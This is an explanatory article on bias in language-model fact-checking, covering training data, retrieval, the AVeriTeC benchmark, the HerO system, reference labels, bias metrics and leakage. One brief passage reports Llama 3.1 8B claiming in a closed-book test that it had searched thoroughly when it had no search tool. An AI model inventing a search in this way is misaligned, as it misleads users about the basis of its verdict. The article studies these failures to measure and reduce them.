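# Bias from training data and web sources in fact-checking by language models

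## How a language model checks a claim, and where bias can enter

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim, a statement that someone can check against evidence, is true. Most current systems use a large language model (LLM) for this, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The model outputs a verdict, a label such as "supported" or "refuted", usually with a few sentences of reasons. Bias here means that wrong verdicts fall more often on one side, group, language or label than on another. It can come from the model's training text, from the web pages the system finds while checking, or from the way the system combines them.

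*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional fact-checkers are the most common intended users of these tools, and that cost often decides whether they adopt one. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) also lists moderators and citizen journalists as intended users. Members of the public mostly ask a general chatbot instead.

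### What the model has stored, and what retrieval adds

An LLM is trained in two phases. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text, most of it from the web. This process doesn't label sentences as true or false. The model learns facts because they help it predict text, and it learns a myth for the same reason if the myth appears often enough. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which shapes its tone, its caution and which requests it refuses.

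A model's stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, is whatever it can say about a claim from training alone. One claim it might check is that Sean Connery, in a letter to Steve Jobs, refused to appear in an Apple commercial. An image of the letter circulates, but it is fake. In *Fake Sean Connery letter to Steve Jobs spreads*, a PolitiFact article from the day Connery died, O'Rourke (2020) rated the claim False and traced the letter to Scoopertino, a satirical site that published it in 2011. Business Insider had mistaken it for real.

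Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, gave this claim to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, in a closed-book test, meaning that the model had nothing to read. The model wrote three questions, answered them itself and settled on "not enough evidence". In one answer, it wrote that a thorough search had found no credible source, although it had no means of searching. It presumably learned this wording from fact-checking articles, where such sentences are common.

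In retrieval, a program searches the web or a fixed collection for documents and places their text in the model's input beside the claim. This can make verdicts much more accurate. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several systems on the 500 development claims of AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 53.2% of verdicts right with no evidence, while InFact, which runs on the same model and searches a document collection, got 72.4%. Retrieval doesn't explain the whole difference, since InFact also splits the task into steps. Annotators had labelled 61% of the claims refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have got more verdicts right than GPT-4o did without evidence.

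Poor documents can make a model less accurate than it would be with no documents. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, from random guessing to full checking systems, on four datasets. When they replaced the documents the systems had found with ones annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, adding retrieved documents lowered the accuracy of the Llama models.

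### AVeriTeC and its four verdicts

Much of the research on bias in these systems uses AVeriTeC. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos built it from the published work of 50 fact-checking organisations, 4,568 claims in all. Every claim carries one of four labels:

- **Supported**: the evidence bears the claim out.
- **Refuted**: the evidence contradicts it.
- **Not enough evidence**: the available evidence does not settle the matter either way.
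- **Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking**: sources disagree, or the claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out important context.

The last label applies, for example, to a politician's claim that the United States had succeeded in cutting greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell between 2007 and 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

One annotator restated each claim so that it made sense by itself. A second broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool that showed only pages older than the claim. A third gave a verdict after seeing only those questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they differed again, the team dropped the claim.

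Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, added 1,215 newer claims to the dataset for a public competition, and Akhtar and colleagues added 1,000 claims from 2024 for the next one. Refuted claims are the most common type in every set, reaching 71.9% in the newest, because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check.

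The competition organisers also supplied a "knowledge store", a set of documents collected in advance for each claim, so that teams did not have to pay for web searches. In the 2024 edition it held an average of 955 documents per claim. To build it, the organisers had ChatGPT write search queries from the claim and from the annotators' questions and answers, added decoy queries with altered names and dates, and kept the first page of Google results for each query. A fact-checking system in real use does not have the answers when it starts to search, so systems score somewhat higher with this store than they would in practice.

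### HerO, stage by stage

HerO is a fact-checking system that uses only openly available models. *HerO at AVeriTeC* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes it in enough detail to follow a claim from start to finish. HerO came second of 21 entries in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, scoring 0.57 against 0.63 for the winner, which ran on GPT-4o. The score credits a correct verdict only when the system's evidence is close enough to the annotators'. The organisers adopted a smaller, faster version of HerO as the baseline for 2025.

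HerO starts from a claim already written as a self-contained sentence. For the AVeriTeC dataset, annotators extracted each claim from its article and added the missing context, which a person or another program has to do in live use.

To build its search query, HerO first has Llama 3.1 70B write eight imaginary fact-checking passages about the claim, on the theory that these will share more vocabulary with real evidence than the claim alone does. The standard prompt lets the model support the claim, refute it, or report missing or conflicting evidence.

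Bakke and Heggelund instead told the smaller Llama 3.1 8B which stance to take. Asked for a passage supporting the Connery claim, the model wrote that a 2008 biography of Jobs by Walter Isaacson had revealed that Connery was approached about a commercial for the Apple II. Isaacson's book came out in 2011, and the satirical article was about the iMac. Asked to refute the claim, the same model wrote that Connery "never declined an offer to appear in an Apple commercial" and called the story a popular myth. Asked for a balanced passage, it added a headline about Connery's "supposed refusal". HerO doesn't treat these passages as evidence and uses them only to guide its search.

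**Retrieval and ranking.** The search has two steps. BM25, a standard formula that scores text by the words it shares with the query, pulls 10,000 sentences out of the knowledge store. A second model then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists of texts with similar meaning, and HerO keeps the ten sentences closest to the query. The query's own list is a plain average over the claim *c* and the eight imagined passages *d*:

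v = [g(c) + g(d₁) + … + g(d₈)] / 9

where *g* is the embedding. So the claim itself supplies one ninth of the query at this step, and text that the model made up supplies the rest. The method does help, though only a little: the match between HerO's sentences and the annotators' answers rose from 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale that runs to 1.

**Evidence.** For each of the ten sentences, a smaller Llama model writes a question that the sentence could answer. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach in the successor, HerO 2, which retrieves whole documents, summarises each in a paragraph and rewrites the summary as a direct answer. The paper's example is the Connery claim. The retrieved document begins with the same sentence as an article on the debunking site Snopes. That sentence introduces a "purported" letter from Connery, and only the article's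 next sentence explains that the letter was a joke. HerO 2's summary combined the two facts. The system then wrote a question about whether the letter was genuine and answered that it was not, because it was part of a satirical article on Scoopertino. *Evidence-backed Fact Checking using RAG and Few-Shot In-Context Learning with LLMs* (2024) describes another entry that produced the same answer from its documents.

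A system that retrieves single sentences from the Snopes page could take the first and miss the second, which suggests why it matters whether a system retrieves sentences or whole documents. In the HerO 2 tests, ten retrieved sentences covered 37% of the facts in the annotators' evidence, while ten whole documents covered 52%.

A final model reads the claim and its ten question-and-answer pairs, then writes a short justification, followed by one of the four labels as its verdict. For the Connery claim, a pair showing that the letter came from a satirical site is clear evidence for the label "refuted".

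Newer systems loosen this fixed order. Usmanova and colleagues describe agents such as FIRE, in which the judging model can request another search when its confidence is low. More searching has not reliably improved verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared several such procedures with a single search, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. With small collections where the evidence was easy to find, the procedures used two to nine times as many model calls for no consistent gain. With full-sized collections, the single search lost accuracy, and the procedures did not recover it.

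### Random and directional error

Suppose two checkers each judge 100 claims, half of them true, and each makes 20 mistakes. The first marks 10 true claims as refuted and 10 false claims as supported, while the second marks 20 true claims as refuted. Both are 80% accurate. But the first marks 50 claims as supported and 50 as refuted, which matches the true split, while the second marks 30 as supported and 70 as refuted, so anyone who relies on it will overestimate how common false claims are. The harm would be greater if the 20 true claims all came from one party or country, but the checker's accuracy would still be 80%.

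Both sorts of error turn up in the tests by Pavlíček and colleagues. They sent the same 293 requests to the same model twice, with settings that should have produced identical replies, and 20 verdicts changed. These changes were close to pure noise. Eleven of them turned a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right, but these nearly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only one claim on each of the three datasets.

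The same system also had safety rules that replaced a verdict with "not enough information" whenever the model's reply did not support it. In the single-search runs on small stores, 34 claims with a true-or-false answer ended up as "not enough information", and for 33 of them the model had been given the complete reference evidence. The model itself chose "not enough information" in 15 of these cases, and the rules overturned a definite verdict in the other 18. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points. The team had used these claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not carry over to new ones, but rules like these can only move verdicts toward "not enough information".

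HerO, by contrast, often gives a definite verdict where human annotators saw doubt. When Bakke and Heggelund ran the small version on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, it labelled 12 claims "not enough evidence" and 12 "conflicting evidence". The annotators' shares for those labels work out to 35 and 38 claims.

### Where direction can enter

*Stored knowledge* matters even in a system that is supposed to judge from documents. In HerO, the imagined passages are drawn from stored knowledge, and they help determine which ten sentences the final model reads. The final model also has its own stored knowledge, which may not agree with the text it is given.

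*Queries* reflect the bias of the person or model that wrote them. The supporting and refuting passages about Connery direct the search towards different text, and Bakke and Heggelund found that slanted passages changed which evidence the search retrieved.

*Available pages* limit what any search can find. The film site JoBlo still presents the Connery story as fact, below a later note that the documents were fabricated. A search that picks out single sentences can return the story without the note. Pages can also be lost for technical reasons. One 2024 team found that for 297 of the 500 development claims, the organisers' software had failed to properly extract at least one of the annotators' documents. Another team reported trouble with PDFs and videos. If official reports tend to be PDFs and rumours tend to be ordinary web pages, trouble reading PDFs could bias the evidence towards rumours.

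The next step is *weighing the evidence*. HerO's published verdict prompt includes the claim, the questions and the answers, but not the publisher of each answer. A sentence from Scoopertino would therefore look much like one from Snopes to the final model, unless the wording revealed its source.

*Post-training rules* act at more than one stage. Llama 3.1 8B declined to write a supporting passage for the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, and Bakke and Heggelund report that it readily wrote critical passages on claims it would not support. In HerO, such a refusal removes one side's search query. The final model's training matters too. Llama 3.1 70B got 54% of development verdicts right when Yoon and colleagues showed it ten examples, and 75.2% after they trained it further on AVeriTeC's own claims. Because 56.8% of those training claims are refuted, a model that learns from them can also learn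 to expect falsehood, which helps on AVeriTeC but biases the model wherever most claims are true.

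## Setting the standard: what counts as a correct verdict and a biased one

To find out whether a checker's errors lean one way, an auditor needs claims with known verdicts. Most audits take these reference verdicts from professional fact-checkers. An auditor can also take them from trusted publishers, from notes that social media users write on each other's posts, or from experts hired to judge the claims. All of these sources make mistakes, and if those mistakes lean one way, an even-handed checker will look biased.

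### How far fact-checkers agree

Two newsrooms that check the same claim usually reach the same conclusion. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between 2016 and August 2022. Only 749 of the Snopes claims, about 6%, had a counterpart at PolitiFact. The two outlets gave identical ratings to 69.6% of these, and the team read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed. In 98 pairs, the cause was that Snopes uses a finer set of labels, which includes "Miscaptioned" and "Scam". Another 59 pairs differed in focus, 57 involved slightly different claims, and 13 differed because one outlet had checked the claim before the evidence was available.

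That left one real contradiction, over whether the politician Ben Carson said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. Carson had written "anyone", which Snopes took to mean immigrants and PolitiFact took to include any American.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker column agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on claims rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". The study compared how the two outlets rated statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential race. Lee and colleagues, who reused Lim's data, count 1,178 articles from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, with 77 claims in common.

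A preliminary version of Lim's study reported "completely opposite" ratings for 14 of the 70 claims that two outlets had both checked, which led to headlines that fact-checkers could not agree on what was true. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, pointed out that none of the ratings were completely opposite. Lim had put both outlets' ratings on five-step scales and then cut each scale in two, so neighbouring ratings near the middle landed on opposite sides. Auditors who reduce graded labels to true and false run the same risk, and should check whether their result holds when the cut moves by one step.

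In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) took 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, all made by Donald Trump as president, and looked for them in the Washington Post's database of statements it considered false or misleading. They found 77.4% of them. For statements in both sources, the outlets' ratings of how deceptive they were correlated only moderately, at 0.45. Because the Post's database included only statements it considered false or misleading, any statement found in both was bound to show agreement on that point. As a partial test in the other direction, the team searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and found one.

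In all these comparisons, both outlets had chosen to check the claim, and each could read the other's work. Agreement was lower in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), where three professional fact-checkers independently researched the same 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, which its software had flagged as possible misinformation or as widely shared. All three fact-checkers chose the same label ("true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell") for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different label for 8.7%. Their accuracy scores correlated at 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on the rest.

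Researchers often report agreement as kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people agree on 90 of 100 claims. If each calls half the claims false, chance would produce 50% agreement, and κ is 0.80. If each calls 90 of them false, chance would produce 82% agreement, and κ drops to 0.44. In an extreme case from another field, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a κ of −0.11 for two annotators who gave the same score 78.6% of the time. Most checked claims are false, so a low κ needs to be read alongside the raw agreement. The three fact-checkers had a κ of 0.38, and their raw agreement figures were also modest.

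Even subject experts can disagree about the correct verdict. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged the same five medical claims from the same research abstracts, and their agreement stayed low after several rounds of changes to the task.

### Trusted publishers, crowds and new annotation

*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more modest standard than truth, called trusted source alignment. This is a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on questions where the facts are uncertain or disputed. It overlaps heavily with truthfulness, but not completely, because trusted publishers are sometimes wrong.

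The trusted publishers in this test were fact-checkers who had signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code, so the test used the usual labels and changed only the meaning of the score. The team collected 20,871 claims in a dataset called FactCheckQA. The publishers had rated 60% of them false and 8% true. The main test left out the other 32%, whose verdicts fit neither label. For each remaining claim, the team gave the model the date and country of the fact-check and asked whether the claim was true.

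The wording of the question changed the results a good deal. PaLM-2 S, a Google model from 2023, accepted 67% of true claims when the question began "Is it true that", but 56% when it began "I saw something today that claimed that". When asked to write short articles based on false claims, the model went along with about 90% of the claims. An auditor therefore has to choose one neutral wording before comparing groups of claims.

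Crowds offer a standard that does not depend directly on newsrooms. Users of the social network X write Community Notes on posts they think are misleading, and X displays a note only when raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), earlier studies found that notes match fact-checkers' verdicts far more often than they contradict them, and medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

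But most false posts never get a note. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate, so the absence of a note is no evidence that a post is true. A displayed note doesn't prove that a post is false either, since 37.4% of the notes displayed on posts that Grok judged true dealt with matters such as framing, missing context or minor details and did not dispute the main claim.

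The gaps are also unlikely to be random. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that X's software holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines. Those notes probably concern the claims that an audit for political bias most needs. Crowd notes are also less independent than they look. They can draw on professional fact-checks, a dependence that *Community Notes* (2025) examines across languages. Since July 2025 X has also let AI systems write notes, so an auditor could be grading one language model against another. People who check the labels in *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark built from notes, are told not to overrule a note with outside knowledge, so errors in the notes carry over into the labels.

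A paid crowd avoids some of this. Allen and colleagues had 1,128 Americans rate the headlines and opening lines of the same 207 articles. The average rating from a politically balanced group of 22 who could see the publisher's name correlated at 0.66 with the three fact-checkers' average, while individual fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62. This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. The crowd's result also depends on averaging many ratings. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), individual workers rating fact-checked political statements agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (between 0.066 and 0.131 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa).

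Hiring experts is the most expensive way to set the standard. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience judge about 300 claims taken from AI answers about the news. Agreement among the specialists, measured by alpha, was 0.39. Most of the disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim, for example whether "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem. Senior experts settled these cases. The specialists were told to label a claim "false" only if it was clearly contradicted and to label anything ambiguous "true", so a stricter checker will seem to reject too many true claims.

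Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 had called false and experts had called true. They found that the judge was right or had a defensible point in 60% of cases. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) describes a similar review of 100 verdicts on which GPT-4 with web search had disagreed with PolitiFact. Two of the paper's authors judged each case independently after reading the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them. They agreed on 60 cases, and in 38 of those they thought the model was not wrong.

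Both reviews covered only apparent errors. If a checker and the reference label share a mistake, the audit counts the checker's verdict as correct. A practical compromise is to use fact-checkers' labels for most of the audit and have experts who haven't seen either verdict re-judge a random sample, including cases where the checker and the label agree.

### The objection that fact-checkers lean

Many people would reject fact-checkers as a standard. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, considered fact-checkers biased. Critics say fact-checkers are partisan in which claims they choose to check and, separately, in how they judge them.

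The choice of which claims to check clearly matters. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, 28.65% of Snopes's ratings were true or mostly true, but only 10.95% of PolitiFact's were. The Washington Post tried to log every false statement Trump made in office, while PolitiFact picked the ones it thought newsworthy. A finding that 80% of one party's checked claims are false is therefore weak evidence about the party's claims in general.

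On the second charge, defenders point out that outlets almost never reach contradictory verdicts. This rules out large quirks in individual outlets, but two outlets with the same lean would also agree. Markowitz and colleagues looked for a partisan difference by repeating their comparison on President Biden's first 100 days, and found that the Post had covered 6 of PolitiFact's 11 statements, a sample too small to settle the question.

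Better evidence comes from Community Notes, which are written by users rather than professional fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024, in work summarised by the Oxford Internet Institute. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025), notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. A partisan gap in flags can therefore arise without professional fact-checkers making the decisions. But users choose which posts to annotate, so the finding does not show that any particular set of fact-checkers' labels is unbiased.

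Second opinions from newsrooms are also getting harder to find. The Duke Reporters' Lab *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June, down from a peak of 464 in 2024, and the Post has ended its Fact Checker column.

### Measures of error and direction

*Accuracy* is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of claims. A program that always gives the most common verdict scores well on FactCheckQA, as it does on AVeriTeC. Answering "false" every time gives an accuracy of 88% on FactCheckQA's true-or-false claims.

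Two error rates give more information:

- False-flag rate = true claims called false / all true claims
- Miss rate = false claims called true / all false claims

Bashlovkina and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on true and on false claims. Guessing scores 0.5. The smallest PaLM-2 model labeled 95% of true claims false and scored 0.51, while the largest labeled 17% of true claims false and scored 0.80. The smallest model would rank higher on plain accuracy, at about 85% against 78%, because most of the claims were false and it labeled nearly every claim false.

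*Macro F1* extends the idea to any number of labels. For each label, precision P is the share of the checker's uses of the label that are correct, and recall R is the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. Then:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "false" gets an F1 of 0.94 for "false" and 0 for "true", so its macro F1 is 0.47. However, macro F1 doesn't measure how far a wrong label is from the correct one, so rating a true claim "mostly true" counts as just as large an error as rating it "pants on fire", PolitiFact's lowest rating.

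Refusals should be counted separately. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, let models answer "not enough information" but left that label out of macro F1 because PolitiFact has no such rating. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 73% accurate and declined 43% of claims. The 73% must refer only to the claims it answered, since a model cannot be right about a claim it declines. GPT-4o therefore gave a correct verdict on only about 42% of all claims. If it declines one side's claims more often, the accuracy figure will not show that directional difference.

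*Calibration* concerns the confidence a checker attaches to its verdicts. If it is well calibrated, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. An auditor should calculate it for each group separately, since overconfidence on one side can cancel underconfidence on the other.

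The basic measure of bias is then the *gap*, which is one group's false-flag rate minus the other's, and likewise for the miss rate.

### A worked example

Suppose politicians on side A make 100 claims, 60 of them false, and politicians on side B make 100, 40 of them false. A checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, whoever makes them. It flags 54 + 4 = 58 of A's claims and 36 + 6 = 42 of B's. The totals differ because A made more false claims. The gap between the two sides is zero for both rates, so the checker has no directional error.

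Now change the error rates. The second checker below is harsh on A and lenient on B, and the third does the opposite.

| Checker | True claims called false (A, B) | False claims called true (A, B) | Claims flagged (A, B) | Accuracy on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 58, 42 | 90% |
| Biased against A | 20%, 5% | 5%, 20% | 65, 35 | 89% |
| Biased against B | 5%, 20% | 20%, 5% | 50, 50 | 86% |

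The bias of these two checkers is visible only in their error rates. The checker biased against A is equally accurate on both sides and only one point less accurate than the even-handed one. The checker biased against B flags the same number of claims from each side, which a casual observer might mistake for fairness.

B's supporters could object even to the first checker. Of the 42 claims it flags from B, 6 (14%) are true, compared with 4 of the 58 (7%) it flags from A. The difference arises because B makes fewer false claims. An imperfect checker with equal error rates will always produce such a difference when the two sides' shares of false claims differ, so an auditor has to decide in advance which kind of equality matters.

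An audit with few true claims can miss a large gap. The second checker's false-flag rates of 20% and 5% are based on 40 and 60 true claims, and the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from roughly 1 to 29 points. With PolitiFact's mix of ratings, an auditor would need about 900 claims from each side to get 100 true or mostly true ones.

Biased labels can also create a gap. Suppose the reference wrongly labels 5 of A's 40 true claims as false. A perfect checker will rate those claims true, so it will appear to miss 5 of A's 65 "false" claims, or 8%, and none of B's. The audit would report a bias in A's favour, while a checker that had learned to copy the labels' bias would get a perfect score. An auditor can catch this by having a politically mixed panel re-judge a sample of claims from each side. The auditor should also compare claims of similar difficulty, since fact-checkers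 may pick blatant falsehoods from one side and borderline ones from the other.

### Leakage

A checker can also score well because it has seen the answer, a problem researchers call leakage. If a fact-check appeared before the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, the model may have learned the verdict from it. A model that searches the web may find the fact-check, as the models with search tested by DeVerna and colleagues could. A high score obtained either way doesn't measure how well the checker would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet.

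An auditor can control for memory by using claims that first appeared after the model's cutoff. Saju and colleagues extended an older dataset to 2024 to test models on claims from before and after the models' cutoffs. Wilde and colleagues replace about 500 of their prompts every month. A drop in accuracy after the cutoff may just mean that the newer claims are harder, so it helps to test a second model with a later cutoff on the same claims. If only the first model gets worse, memory is the likelier explanation. The auditor should date claims by when they first appeared, not by when they were fact-checked. For example, PolitiFact checked the Connery letter in 2020, but the letter had been online since 2011.

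To stop search results from revealing the verdict, Bashlovkina and colleagues kept only those published before the date of the fact-check. The results can still include an earlier fact-check of the same claim. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated "Unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later and cited Snopes. A search limited to pages older than PolitiFact's article could return the one from Snopes.

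Setting the limit at the date of the claim, as AVeriTeC's annotators did, closes that gap but may change the correct verdict, since "Unproven" can be the best answer on the day a claim is made. The reference verdict therefore needs a date too. Wilde and colleagues gave their experts the date of each AI answer so they could judge it by what was known then. Date filters also fail when a page changes after publication. A filter that relied on the original date of JoBlo's Connery story would let in the later note that debunks it.

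Leakage can distort the gap between groups as well as the overall score. If fact-checkers have covered one party or language more thoroughly, a model will find more ready-made answers for that group's claims and make fewer errors on them, even if it judges new claims from both groups equally well. An auditor can separate leakage from judgement by testing claims from after the training cutoff twice, once with fact-checking sites and copies of their articles blocked and once with normal search. The blocked run tests the model's own judgement, while the normal run is closer to what users will get, since it makes sense for a working system to use published fact-checks.

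## Testing what the model believes before it searches

For an auditor, a model "believes" a claim if it tends to label the claim true when it has no sources to read. This tendency comes from pretraining and post-training and persists when the model searches, but the auditor has to turn search off to measure it.

### How training text turns into a verdict

Pretraining scores each of the model's next-word predictions with a simple formula:

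loss = −log p(next word | the words before it)

Each adjustment to the model reduces the loss, so training on a sentence that asserts or denies a claim makes that assertion or denial slightly more probable. When a user later asks whether the claim is true, the model gives the answer that these adjustments, and then post-training, have made most probable.

How often a claim appears in the training data therefore matters a lot. If a thousand pages tell a story and ten debunk it, the model gets a hundred times as much training on the story as on the correction. The classic demonstration is TruthfulQA, a 2022 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans of questions that people often get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. According to Bakke and Heggelund, the false answers tended to repeat popular misconceptions. Larger models were generally less truthful, presumably because they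 had learned the misconceptions better. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, because its questions and answers have been online for years and a current model may have learned them. Size also no longer reduces accuracy in the same way. On fact-checkers' claims, Google's largest PaLM-2 model of 2023 did far better than its smallest.

Repeated wording has a separate effect, because models memorise only a small part of their training text but are more likely to memorise phrases that recur. Waight, Yang and colleagues, who make this point in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language with little other training text and few speakers elsewhere.

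Training data also has gaps. If almost no page discusses a claim, the model can only judge it by its resemblance to other claims. Censors create some of these gaps by removing criticism before any crawler can copy it. Others have commercial causes, as state-owned outlets often publish without a paywall, while newspapers such as the New York Times are suing to keep their articles out of training data.

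A model draws more heavily on training text in the language of the question, such as Chinese pages when it is asked in Chinese. The training cutoff also limits what it knows. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, so that model should have no stored knowledge of a claim that first appeared in 2024, and it may report outdated facts as current.

### The closed-book test

An auditor can run the test in six steps.

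1. Collect claims with reference verdicts and dates, sorted into the groups to compare. If the comparison is between languages, translate the same claims rather than collecting new ones.
2. Turn off search and confirm that it is off, for example by asking about an event from last week. Using a developer interface instead of the consumer app is not enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, queried Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT through such interfaces, and the answers often cited articles it had published only days earlier.
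3. Put every claim in the same neutral wording, and let the model answer "not enough evidence".
4. Ask again, this time allowing only "true" or "false". A model that declines most claims can still lean one way on them.
5. Report the false-flag rate, the miss rate and the share of claims declined for each group. Count an outright refusal to discuss the topic separately from "not enough evidence".
6. Run the full checker on the same claims and compare the two sets of verdicts one by one.

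With an open model, the auditor can replace the fourth step with a finer measure, taken from the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers:

lean = log p("true") − log p("false")

A positive number means the model favours "true". Some models prefer one of the two words regardless of the claim, so the useful figure is the difference in average lean between two groups of claims with the same reference verdict.

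The auditor also has to repeat the test for each model. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a comparison by a fact-checking platform, five frontier models disagreed on 63% of 1,000 user-submitted claims. Having five labels to choose from makes small disagreements easy, but the figure is still too high to assume that one model's results apply to another.

Bakke and Heggelund ran a version of the closed-book test on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims and compared the verdicts with those of the full HerO system. The test and HerO both used Llama 3.1 8B, the small 2024 model. The counts in the last column are calculated from their agreement rates.

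| Verdict | From stored knowledge | With retrieved evidence | Same verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 133 | 334 | 108 |
| Supported | 99 | 142 | 38 |
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 12 | 8 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 12 | 2 |

Without documents, the model answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of claims, against 2.4% for the full system, and the two gave the same verdict on only 31%. Most of the disagreement came from the model's "not enough evidence" answers, which accounted for 227 of the 344 claims with different verdicts.

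The other rows are better evidence of what the model had stored. From memory, the model called 232 claims supported or refuted, and the full system, which uses retrieval, gave the same verdict on 146 of them (63%). The system agreed with 81% of the "refuted" verdicts but only 38% of the "supported" ones. Most of that gap arises because the system called 67% of all claims refuted and 28% supported, so memory verdicts picked at random would have matched at about those rates. The model's actual verdicts beat those rates by 14 percentage points for "refuted" and 10 for "supported", so it knew only a little about these claims.

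These rates measure agreement, not accuracy, so when the two verdicts differ, the one from memory may be right. The model's written justifications are little help in telling which verdict is right. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the two sets of justifications scored 0.61 when the verdicts agreed and 0.58 when they differed.

The 47% figure also depends on how the researchers asked. Saju and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a much larger set of claims, again without evidence, and it declined to judge only 10% of them. Their prompt asked for only a label, true or false, with "no verdict" as a fallback. In Bakke and Heggelund's procedure, the model also answered its own questions, so it had plenty of opportunity to write that it had found no sources. The claims differed too, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap, but an auditor shouldn't treat how often a model declines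 as a fixed property of that model.

### Thirty languages and two kinds of claim

Saju and colleagues ran the broadest closed-book test of this kind, using 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024. They reduced the fact-checkers' ratings to two, counting "partly false" and "misleading" as false, and used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims into those stated as facts and those expressed as opinions. In a hand check of 50 claims, GPT-3.5 had sorted 48 correctly.

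| Model | Claims declined | Accuracy, stated as fact | Accuracy, expressed as opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 43.2% | 60.9% |

All five models, which date from 2024 or earlier, did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims stated as opinions. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models relied on tone, formality and plausibility, which help with an overheated opinion but not with a plain statistic. Base rates could also explain the gap: if more of the opinion claims were false, a model that labels claims false by default would score better on them without being any better at assessing them. Accuracy alone can't separate the two explanations.

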